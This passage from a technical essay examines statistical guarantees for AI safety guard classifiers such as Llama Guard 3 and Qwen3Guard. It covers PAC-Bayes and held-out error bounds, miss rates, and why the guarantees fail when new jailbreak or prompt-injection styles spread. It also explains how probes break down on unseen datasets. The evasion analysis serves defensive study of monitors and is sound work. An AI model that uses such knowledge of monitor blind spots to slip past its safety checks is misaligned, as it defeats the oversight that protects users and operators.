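Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this prior to show that language models do more than memorise their training text. They trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch, but let the weights vary only within a small, randomly chosen family. The certificate limited the model's error in predicting the next token to 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way got a vacuous certificate, although it was a far better model, needing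 only 4.35 bits per token to encode new text. The restricted model needed 10.53 and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to larger models by treating single tokens, instead of whole documents, as the data points.

These models started from random weights, so the description had to contain everything they learned. Lamb and colleagues start from a trained guard model and describe only the change they make to it. *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why this works so much better. It proves that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the sample error is distributed under the prior. A tight bound therefore needs a prior that gives good classifiers a reasonable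 share of its probability, as a prior centred on Llama Guard 3 does, unlike one centred on random weights.

### An adaptor of 80 bits

Lamb and colleagues freeze the guard model and train an adaptor, a small set of extra numbers that modifies its weights. The usual kind of adaptor, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. Their own variant, LoRA-GT, replaces each weight matrix $W_0$ with

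$$W_0 + A\,(v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,B$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ come from a decomposition of $W_0$, and the $P_i$ are random matrices that a computer can regenerate from a stored seed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$, which all the matrices in a layer share. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so with $u=1$, training adjusts just 32 numbers.

Quantisation then rounds each number to one of a few values. With 2 bits per number, the possible values are $-s$, 0 and $s$, where $s$ is a scale stored in 16 bits. The 32 numbers take up 64 bits. LoRA-GT uses one scale for all layers, which brings the total to 80 bits. If every layer had its own scale, the scales would take up 512 bits and the total would be 576. The random seed and a flag for the file format add a few more bits to LoRA-GT's total.

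A short code also has to state how long the description is. For a description of $L$ bits, the length of this code in bits is

$$c = k + 1 + 2\lfloor\log_2(k+1)\rfloor$$

where $k$ is $\log_2 L$ rounded down. The complexity term is then at most $(L+c)\ln 2$ nats. For 80 bits, $k$ is 6 and $c$ is 11, which gives $91\ln 2$, or 63.1 nats. For 576 bits, $c$ is 16, which gives 410.3 nats.

The bound itself is equivalent to the kl bound used in earlier sections, with a slightly smaller logarithm, $\ln((2+\sqrt{2n})/\delta)$. If the adapted model misclassifies 15% of the sample and $\delta$ is 0.05, the certified error rates are:

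| Items in the sample | 576-bit adaptor | 80-bit adaptor |
|---|---|---|
| 792 | 64.6% | 33.5% |
| 300,567 | 17.0% | 15.8% |

These are the smallest and largest sample sizes that Lamb and colleagues used. Sharing the scale turns a vacuous certificate into an informative one on the small sample but makes little difference on the large one.

The posterior puts all its weight on the quantised adaptor, so the certificate covers the deployed model if the operator uses the quantised version. The description must include every choice that depended on the sample. For example, picking the best of 22 configurations after seeing the results adds 5 bits.

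The frozen guard adds nothing to the description, whatever its size. Leaving it out is legitimate only if its makers did not train it on the certification sample. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any overlap, but it is possible, because BeaverTails, the largest of their benchmarks, was public before Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard existed.

### Error bounds on four benchmarks

The five guards are Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion). Egida contains jailbreak attempts with responses from ten open-weight models. OpenAI Moderation contains user prompts only. In Aegis 2.0, an item counts as harmful if either the prompt or the response is unsafe, and in BeaverTails only if the response is unsafe. The table shows each LoRA-GT model's error rate on test items, followed by its certified error rate at 95% confidence.

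| Guard model | Egida (792 items) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis 2.0 (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8% / 36.7% | 15.8% / 25.8% | 17.7% / 18.6% | 16.8% / 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4% / 39.5% | 20.2% / 30.5% | 28.2% / 32.2% | 21.3% / 22.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3% / 36.1% | 14.9% / 29.8% | 13.9% / 22.7% | 16.5% / 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.4% / 25.9% | 17.6% / 23.5% | 18.2% / 20.0% |
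| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8% / 36.0% | 14.3% / 26.5% | 15.1% / 17.8% | 16.2% / 16.9% |

All 20 certificates are below 50%, the error of a coin toss, and every test error is below its certificate. On BeaverTails, the gap between test error and certificate is at most 1.8 percentage points. The size of the guard matters little, since the smallest Qwen3Guard gets almost the same certificates as the largest on Egida and BeaverTails.

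The certificates for ordinary LoRA were vacuous in every case, even with 300,567 items. Its descriptions on BeaverTails took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The shortest took more than 1.8 nats per item, but a certificate below 50% requires at most 0.69 nats per item, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample. The certificates for LoRA-XS, an adaptor of intermediate size, were between 21% and 24% on BeaverTails but above 96% on Egida.

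Ordinary LoRA was more accurate than LoRA-GT. Its test error on BeaverTails was 14.0% to 14.6%, 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than LoRA-GT's. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, which is fair for most models on BeaverTails but less so on other benchmarks. LoRA-GT raised the test error of Qwen3Guard 4B from 8.7% to 17.3% on Egida, and that of Llama Guard 3 1B from 11.8% to 28.2% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, most of the loss came from training so few numbers rather than from rounding them. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best certificates on average on the two small benchmarks, while 4 bits worked better on the two large ones, where extra bits add little to the bound.

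The Egida certificates are also weak evidence that fine-tuning helped. An unadapted guard has no fine-tuning changes to describe, so its complexity term is zero. An unadapted guard with a sample error of about 32% on Egida would therefore get the same 38.2% certificate as the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B.

The BeaverTails certificates look much stronger, but they treat the 300,567 training records as independent. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the full dataset of 333,963 records covers only 99,734 different question-answer pairs and 16,851 different prompts. On average, 3.34 crowdworkers labelled each pair, and each label is a separate record. A cautious correction would count each prompt as one observation, which would raise the certificate for Llama Guard 3 8B from 20% to about 27%.

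The repeated labels also limit how low any error rate on this dataset can be. Crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe. If this is the chance that two workers agree, they disagree on about 18% of pairs. A classifier always gives the same text the same verdict, so it must contradict some of these labels. Even the best possible classifier would then have an error rate between 9% and 18%.

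### Certifying on held-out items instead

Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with test bounds computed on held-out data, setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When they held out very little, the PAC-Bayes certificate was tighter by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became the tighter of the two at about 10% on Egida (79 items) and OpenAI Moderation (134 items), and at about 1% on Aegis (290 items). On BeaverTails the two stayed within 0.03 of each other. The held-out bound was a kl bound, which is slightly looser than the binomial bound described earlier.

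Held-out data also let a developer certify the more accurate adaptor. On Egida, the ordinary LoRA version of Qwen3Guard 4B misclassified 17 of 196 test items. Lamb and colleagues had picked it from six configurations for its low test error. After correcting for that selection, the binomial bound certifies an error rate of at most about 15% with 95% confidence. The LoRA-GT version has a certificate of 36.1%. To get the better certificate, the developer has to keep 196 labelled items, about a fifth of the total, out of training.

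Held-out bounds have long been tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds for other neural networks too. According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks* (2025), the best PAC-Bayes bounds are still significantly weaker than estimates from a train-test split. Many researchers have tightened them by training the prior on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantees are usually close to those from training on that part and testing on the rest.

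A PAC-Bayes certificate can also help choose between adaptors. For Llama Guard 3 1B, Lamb and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a LoRA-GT configuration: by the tightest certificate, or by the lowest error on a 10% validation split. Average test error was nearly the same (21.7% using certificates and 20.9% using validation), but choosing by certificate kept all the data for training and gave tighter certificates on every benchmark.

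### From an error bound to a miss rate

A certified error rate limits the miss rate indirectly. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful items in the distribution that the certificate covers. The error rate is a weighted average of the two kinds of error:

$$\text{error rate} = \pi\cdot\text{miss rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}$$

In the worst case, all the errors are misses. An error rate of at most $R$ therefore guarantees a miss rate of at most $R/\pi$. Similarly, the false-alarm rate is at most $R/(1-\pi)$.

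In BeaverTails, 55.36% of records are unsafe. The best certificate bounds the error rate at 16.9%, which limits the miss rate to $0.169/0.5536$, or 30.5%, so the classifier detects at least 69.5% of harmful responses. The weakest certificate, 22.6%, guarantees 59.2% detection. The best certificate also limits the false-alarm rate, but only to 37.9%, far above the 1% an operator might accept. If a classifier's error rate can't go below 9% on this dataset, this calculation can't guarantee 90% detection, because the limit on the miss rate would be at least $0.09/0.5536$, or about 16%.

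If only 0.1% of items are harmful, the conversion is useless for any realistic classifier. An error bound of 16.9% becomes a miss-rate bound of $0.169/0.001 = 169$, but a miss rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee that a classifier catches 90% of harmful items, the error bound would have to be at most 0.01%, but a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a total error rate of about 1% even if it catches every harmful item.

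Because the miss rate depends only on the harmful items, an operator could apply the 30.5% limit from BeaverTails to this traffic, but only if its harmful items resembled those in BeaverTails, where a small model, Alpaca-7B, answered provocative questions written by testers. For their certificates, Lamb and colleagues assume that "generator weights, decoding procedure, system prompt, and prompt distribution remain unchanged" after certification, where the generator is the model whose responses the guard checks. Even the certificate for Egida's mixture of ten generators does not apply to one of the ten alone.

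The Brier certificates give a miss-rate limit that holds at any threshold. If a harmful item's predicted probability of harm is at most $t$, it contributes at least $(1-t)^2$ to the Brier risk. A Brier risk of at most $B$ therefore limits the miss rate at threshold $t$ to

$$\frac{B}{\pi(1-t)^2}$$

For Qwen3Guard 8B on BeaverTails, $B$ is 0.138. If the operator flags everything with a predicted probability above 5%, the miss rate is at most 27.6%. The same argument bounds the false-alarm rate by $B/((1-\pi)t^2)$, which is vacuous at this threshold.

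A developer who has the adaptor and the labels can apply the previous section's bound for each class directly, with the adaptor's description length as the complexity term, and doesn't need either conversion. BeaverTails has about 166,000 harmful training records. If these records were independent and an 80-bit adaptor missed 15% of them, the bound would limit the true miss rate to 16.1%.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify the miss rate directly, using held-out attacks and the binomial bound. They turn a general-purpose language model into a guardrail by changing only its system prompt. One of their methods writes 20 candidate prompts, tries to certify each with a correction for the number of candidates, and keeps the certified prompt that blocks the fewest harmless requests. It found no certifiable prompt in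 four of twelve settings for detecting prompt injection (instructions that an attacker sends to the model directly or hides in text it reads). A second method, which rewrites prompts in response to earlier certificates, found a certifiable prompt in all twelve.

With the miss rate capped at 10% with 90% confidence and GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the second method's prompt missed 1% of test attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of hidden instructions. It also blocked 22% of harmless inputs, a false-alarm rate far too high for general traffic. Jawad and colleagues guarantee detection by certifying a limit on the miss rate, but they leave joint control of false alarms as an open problem.

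### An AUC certificate for the same adaptors

Nobody appears to have published a PAC-Bayes certificate on AUC for a harmful-content classifier, but Lamb and colleagues have nearly everything needed to compute one. The AUC theorem of Ralaivola and colleagues holds for any posterior, including one that puts all its weight on a single quantised adaptor, so the complexity term would stay the same. The theorem also requires a score for each item, which could be the probability of "unsafe" that Lamb and colleagues already compute for their Brier certificates. The developer would run the adapted guard over the training data once, break ties at random, and count how many harmful-harmless pairs it ranks correctly.

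The effective sample size would be the number of items in the rarer class. In BeaverTails this is the harmless class, with about 134,000 training records. For an 80-bit adaptor at $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side of the theorem is

$$\frac{63.1 + \ln(134{,}000/0.05)}{134{,}000} = 0.00058$$

A sample AUC of 0.90 would then give a certified AUC of 0.889, and a sample AUC of 0.98 would give 0.975. These sample AUCs are illustrative, since Lamb and colleagues don't report AUCs. The repeated labels would weaken these certificates too, because a valid bound would have to count each group of related records as one observation. Egida's rarer class has at most 396 items, so with the same adaptor and a sample AUC of 0.95, the certified AUC would be at most about 0.72.

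With enough data, it is possible to get a fairly tight AUC certificate for a real guard model. The operator would still learn very little from it about detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In general, an AUC of at least 0.975 does not guarantee any detection at that rate, and if the ROC curve is concave, it guarantees a detection rate of only 20%.

The same scores could support a much more useful certificate. Suppose the developer picks one of 1,024 thresholds listed in advance, which adds 10 bits to the description, and the classifier flags 0.5% of the harmless BeaverTails records. If the records are independent, the bounds for the two classes would limit the true false-alarm rate to 0.8% and the true miss rate to at most two percentage points above the miss rate measured on the sample.

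## What the i.i.d. assumption says about traffic, and where it fails

A certificate computed in March covers April's traffic only if that traffic comes from the same source, one independent item at a time. For a bound on AUC or on the detection rate, this assumption amounts to four claims:

1. Harmful items keep the same distribution.
2. Harmless items keep the same distribution.
3. Each item arrives independently of the others.
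4. Labels keep their meaning, so a text that counted as harmless in March still counts as harmless in April.

For a company that runs a coding assistant, the first claim fails if users pick up a jailbreak that nobody was using in March. The second fails if the company starts selling to security teams, who often ask innocent questions about malware. The third fails if one person's script sends a thousand versions of the same request, and the fourth fails if the company bans a kind of request that it used to allow. The i.i.d. assumption also implies a constant prevalence, but bounds on AUC and on the detection rate can hold without it.

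### When only the prevalence changes

Statisticians call a change in prevalence alone "label shift" or "prior shift". As in the example with ten scores, it leaves AUC, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate unchanged. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the exact condition for AUC to stay unchanged, which is that the scores within each class keep their distribution.

The share of alarms that are correct does change. Suppose a classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and reads a million exchanges:

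| Prevalence | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A bound on the overall error rate is no longer guaranteed to hold when the prevalence of harmful items changes. A classifier that misses 30% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has an error rate of 1.3% when 1% of items are harmful, but 15.5% when half are. A certificate on AUC is less sensitive to such changes than the error-rate certificates that Lamb and colleagues computed.

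When prevalence changes, the mix of cases usually changes too. Doctors call this the spectrum effect, and *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with simulations. If a disease is defined by a trait above a cut-off, such as high blood sugar, a population with less disease also has milder cases. A larger share of its patients lie just above the cut-off, where tests make the most mistakes, so the detection rate falls. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection detects 97% of cases when researchers compare hospital patients with people from an orthopaedic clinic, but only 72% in the general population. The paper also cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and accuracy.

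Safety benchmarks could mislead in the same way. If a developer tests a classifier on blatant requests for bomb-making instructions and plainly innocent questions about cooking, the classifier will score higher than it does on live traffic with more borderline cases.

### A new attack style

Suppose a share $w$ of harmful traffic now uses an attack style that the certified distribution did not contain, and harmless traffic is unchanged. This is one form of covariate shift, in which the texts change but the right label for any given text does not. A random harmful item uses an old style with probability $1-w$ and the new one with probability $w$, so

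$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-w)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{old}} + w\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new}}$$

The detection rate at the operator's threshold is a weighted average with the same weights. The certificate limits only the old terms.

If the AUC is 0.99 on old attacks and 0.70 on new ones, and $w$ is 0.3, the overall AUC is $0.7\times0.99 + 0.3\times0.70 = 0.903$. The table repeats this for other values of $w$ and gives the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. The equal-spread normal model, applied to each group of attacks, puts detection at 83% for old attacks and 6% for new ones. The last column assumes that the developer has certified the AUC of 0.99 on old attacks but knows nothing about the new style.

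| Share of new attacks | Overall AUC | Detection rate in the normal model | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 83% | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.961 | 75% | 0.891 |
| 30% | 0.903 | 60% | 0.693 |
| 50% | 0.845 | 44% | 0.495 |

The guaranteed AUC is so low because the new attacks could all score below every harmless item, which would make their AUC zero. At $w=0.5$, the guarantee is no better than random guessing.

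A direct certificate on the detection rate has the same weakness. If it guarantees 95% detection on old attacks, the overall rate is sure to stay above 90% only while new attack styles make up less than about 5% of harmful traffic. More data from March would not help, because the March data don't contain the new attacks.

The gap between old and new terms can be large for real guard models. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flags 85% of one curated set of violations but only 54% of attacks hidden in the data an AI agent reads, at similar false-alarm rates.

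### Why a new style can spread

New styles turn up in live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the security company Sangfor had 15 threat scenarios to add to its guardrail between April and June 2026. Users also copy each other. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues describe how people discover a jailbreak, share it online and then adopt it in large numbers. In their 2023 data, the miss rate of a detector trained on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

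The classifier itself can make $w$ grow. Suppose it blocks 90% of attempts in old styles and 10% of attempts in a new style, which starts at 1% of harmful traffic. Each blocked attempt leads to one more attempt in the same style the next week, and each successful attempt leads to two. Attempts in the new style then grow by 90% a week and attempts in old styles by 10%. After seven weeks the new style makes up 32% of harmful traffic, and the overall detection rate has fallen from 89% to 65%. These growth rates are invented. The shift only requires people to repeat what worked, even if they don't understand the classifier. Attackers who adapt to the classifier can make the shift faster and larger.

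Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that change the data. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. A developer who collects a sample while an old classifier is running, and uses it to certify a new one, bounds the quantity on the left below. The operator will experience the one on the right:

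$$\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{old}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta_{\text{new}}) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{new}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta_{\text{new}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on an item $Z$, such as 1 for a miss. The two can differ even if the bound is perfectly tight, because deploying the new classifier changes what people send.

Strategic classification is the special case in which people alter their inputs to get a better decision, as when loan applicants open or close accounts to raise their credit scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to improve their outcomes when the classifier is kept secret. A chatbot's users can at least see which of their requests it refuses.

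One response is to keep retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution changes only slightly when the model does. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks fail the convexity condition, and the distribution could change a lot if a small change to a classifier opens a gap that thousands of users then exploit. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so it doesn't cover traffic that changes because a new style spreads from another chatbot.

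Retraining can still work well in practice. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts, which cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But every retrained detector would need its own certificate, and the detector's verdicts can't be used as the labels for it, because each missed jailbreak would be counted as a harmless item correctly let through.

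### Changes in harmless traffic

Even without an attacker, harmless traffic changes whenever a company launches a product, enters a new country or attracts a different kind of customer. At one threshold, Alfano and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 0.09% on ordinary coding and 2.00% on harmless cybersecurity requests. If a company's harmless traffic went from all ordinary coding to 10% cybersecurity requests, its false-alarm rate would triple, to 0.28%.

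If harmful and harmless traffic both change, the AUC averages over four kinds of pair, because the harmful item and the harmless item can each be of an old or a new type. The certificate covers only the pairs in which both items are of an old type. If 30% of harmful items and 30% of harmless items are of a new type, the certificate covers 49% of pairs.

Operators can watch for such changes by comparing the scores of recent traffic with those of a reference sample. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a monitor of this kind, which detected 86.8% of artificial shifts. Most of those shifts were switches from harmless prompts to mainly harmful ones, which are easier to notice than a new attack style in one exchange out of 100,000. On varied production traffic, the monitor's false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent without recalibration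 on representative traffic, because harmless traffic varied enough to look like a shift.

Scores can change even when the texts don't, for example when an update to the main model changes the activations that a probe reads. In one test in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), such an update multiplied the false-alarm rate by about 17 at a threshold meant to keep it at 1%, while the AUC only fell from 0.917 to 0.911. Most of the failures in the main tests were also excess false alarms, but in one case the unchanged threshold let too much through, and tracking AUC alone would not have revealed either problem.

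### When labels change their meaning

Lamb and colleagues define the correct label as a fixed function of the prompt and response, and Piet and colleagues also assume that the label of a given text never changes. But the policies that determine these labels can change. A company might decide after an incident that its assistant should no longer write working exploits for known software flaws, even for customers who say they are testing their own systems. This is usually called concept shift, where the texts stay the same but some of their correct labels change.

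When harm is rare, a small policy change can greatly reduce a classifier's AUC and detection rate. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a new policy reclassifies another one in 10,000 from harmless to harmful. Half of all harmful items are now ones the classifier learned to let through. If it scores them like harmless items, an AUC of 0.99 falls to about 0.75, and a detection rate of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1% falls to about 46%. The false-alarm rate barely changes, because the reclassified items were a negligible share of harmless traffic.

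Unlabelled traffic can't reveal a change in the labels when the inputs stay the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares how this and other shifts affect classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. After a change in prevalence, reweighting the data restored most of the lost precision, although the system then answered fewer than half of requests. When only the labels changed, reweighting by input couldn't correct for it, and the system needed fresh labels. Even with 2,000 checks, monitoring caught a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

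### Campaigns and conversations

A sample can come from the right distribution and still contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful items from 50 separate campaigns, each of which sent 20 variants of one request. In the dependency graph of Ralaivola and colleagues, every item is joined to the other 19 in its campaign, so the fractional chromatic number is 20 and the effective sample size is $1000/20 = 50$. With a complexity term of 100 bits and no misses, the PAC-Bayes bound on the miss rate rises from 7.6% to 78%. A held-out binomial bound, using one item from each campaign, rises from 0.3% to 5.8%.

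Campaigns of unequal size reduce the effective sample size even further. If one campaign sent 500 of the 1,000 items and the other 500 items are unrelated, the effective sample size is 2. Ralaivola and colleagues note that leaving out some items can improve the bound, if the developer chooses them before computing it. Here, keeping only one item from the large campaign would leave 501 independent items.

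Public benchmarks have similar dependencies. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes building Egida by applying a variety of jailbreaks to every unsafe request in a collection. Two items can therefore share a request or a jailbreak template, so the 792 Egida items that Lamb and colleagues used for certification may be equivalent to a smaller independent sample.

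Even if the certificate is correct, dependence in future traffic can also make the number of misses vary widely from month to month. Suppose the true miss rate is 10% and 1,000 harmful items arrive next month. If the items are independent, the classifier will probably miss between 80 and 120. If they come from ten independent campaigns of 100 items each, and the classifier catches either all or none of each campaign, it will miss nothing in 35% of months and at least 200 items in 26% of months. Both cases average 100 misses a month, but the operator has to deal with much worse months in the second.

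In a conversation, by contrast, neighbouring turns are closely related and the connection weakens with distance. The coefficient $\beta(a)$ measures how much the past can still change the probabilities of events at least $a$ steps later, and a sequence is called β-mixing if $\beta(a)$ tends to zero as $a$ grows.

For such data, Ralaivola and colleagues use a method due to Bin Yu. They cut a sequence of $m$ items into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of $a$ items each, so that $m = 2\mu a$, and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Within each group, neighbouring blocks are $a$ items apart and therefore nearly independent if $\beta(a)$ is small. The chromatic argument then gives, with confidence $1-\delta$ and for every posterior,

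$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e_Q\,\|\,e_Q) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\mu+2) - \ln\delta'}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta' = \delta - 2(\mu-1)\,\beta(a)$ is what remains of $\delta$ after allowing for the leftover dependence between blocks.

The bound uses the number of blocks in each group, $\mu$, as its sample size instead of the number of items. With 100,000 turns and blocks of 50, the effective sample size is 1,000. If $\beta(50)$ is 0.00001, the complexity term is 100 bits and the classifier makes no errors, the bound on the error rate is 7.7%. It would be 0.08% if all 100,000 turns were independent. The bound exists only if $\beta(50)$ is below 0.000025, because otherwise $\delta'$ is zero or negative. Longer blocks make $\beta(a)$ smaller but leave fewer blocks.

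The developer usually doesn't know $\beta(a)$. Karagulyan and Alquier (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, point out that earlier bounds of this type assume a limit on such constants and are invalid if that assumption is wrong. For Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, they instead estimate the constant from the data. This works when the number of possible states is finite, but the estimate becomes unreliable if some states are very rare. With infinitely many states, it needs strong extra assumptions. The method is a poor fit for conversations in which each turn depends on everything before it.

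### Why "stationary" still excludes new attacks

Both of these bounds for sequences require the data to be stationary, meaning that a stretch of traffic of any given length has the same distribution whenever it starts. Items may depend on each other, but April's traffic must be statistically like March's. If a jailbreak has no chance of appearing in March and is common in April, the sequence is not stationary, and no choice of block length makes the bound valid.

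One could try to rescue the assumption by supposing that attack styles come and go at a steady rate, so that traffic could be stationary over many years even though any particular month looks new. The developer would then have to observe many styles, because a large number of items would not make up for having seen only a few. Suppose each style lasts about three months, so blocks must be at least that long. Three years of logs then give 12 blocks, and $\mu$ is 6. Even with no misses, no complexity term and $\beta(a)=0$, the bound on the miss rate would be 61%.

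Other bounds don't assume stationarity. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) explains that many of them instead require a limit on how fast the data drift, or on how much recent data differ from future data.

### A certified distribution that contains attacks

Lamb and colleagues offer the best defence of the i.i.d. assumption, which they say "places no restriction on the content of the distribution". It allows unusual traffic and attacks, though people sometimes think it rules them out. The sample and the later traffic only have to come from the same source, however hostile. Their example is Egida, which includes jailbreak attempts. They add that if the distribution changes, a developer can recompute the certificate for an existing adaptor with a single pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution.

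Old jailbreaks stay in circulation, so an operator gains something from a guarantee that covers them. The guarantee also allows for new texts, as long as they come from the same mixture of styles. For example, a new request in a familiar jailbreak template can be an ordinary draw from the certified distribution.

But Egida could only include jailbreaks that were known when it was built. A distribution full of known attacks gives no probability, or far too little, to a style that someone invents next year. For that style, the certificate has the same gap as one computed on traffic with no attacks. Lamb and colleagues leave such changes out of scope.

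Recomputing the certificate also takes more work than a single pass, because someone has to find and label the new attacks first. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a tenth of the harmful ones use the new style, a random sample needs about 2.9 million exchanges to include 29 examples, the smallest number that can certify 90% detection of that style. Labelling only the exchanges that the classifier flagged wouldn't work, because that sample would contain no misses, however many attacks had got through.

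## How much performance falls on attacks from new sources

A PAC-Bayes bound on AUC covers only the sources in its sample, but attackers keep producing new ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. Their AUC fell from above 0.99 on new prompts from the training datasets to between 0.83 and 0.92 on the left-out datasets.

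### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include office emails and everyday instructions. The classifiers are probes on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. They score only prompts, so the results apply only by analogy to classifiers that score responses.

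Fomin tested the probes in three ways. Cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. The next test used official test sets, which six of the datasets provide. In both cases, the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. For the last test, called leave-one-dataset-out, Fomin removed an entire dataset, trained a probe on the rest and scored the removed prompts, then repeated this for every dataset. (Two datasets with the same format counted as one, which left 17.)

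For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, 0.997 on the official test sets and 0.912 on left-out datasets. The first two figures agree closely, and neither gave any warning of the third. Probes on three other models showed the same pattern:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on left-out datasets | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
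| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

A larger model doesn't necessarily help. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had an AUC of 0.910 on left-out datasets.

The drop in performance varied widely between datasets. On the password-extraction prompts, the Llama-3.1-8B probe's miss rate was 0.5% on the official test set and 20.6% when Fomin left the dataset out of training. On Enron emails, all of them harmless, the false-alarm rate was 0.8% on the test set and 17.4% when the emails were left out of training. On another dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Results for one model were also a poor guide to results for another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of one set of attacks hidden in the data that an agent reads, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none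 of them.

The pooled AUC of 0.912 combines scores from a different probe for each dataset, so it isn't quite the AUC of any single classifier. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled figure can count a pair as wrongly ordered even though either probe alone would have ranked it correctly. But pooling can't explain the whole problem. Fomin also computed the AUC separately for each of six datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, using only one probe at a time, and it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

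### Why the probes did worse

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset, for example by treating anything formatted like an Enron email as harmless. To check whether the activations contain this information, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

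This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fomin took the 50 features with the most weight in a harm-detecting probe and retrained the probe without each dataset in turn. For 14 of the 50, leaving out a single dataset cut the feature's weight by at least half or reversed its sign. These features were useful mainly because of which datasets were in the training data.

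It's less clear that such shortcuts caused the fall in AUC. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the average AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap either. On five datasets with a substantial share of both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was unfamiliar.

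Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes and training the probe against a model that predicts the dataset. The remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify harm.

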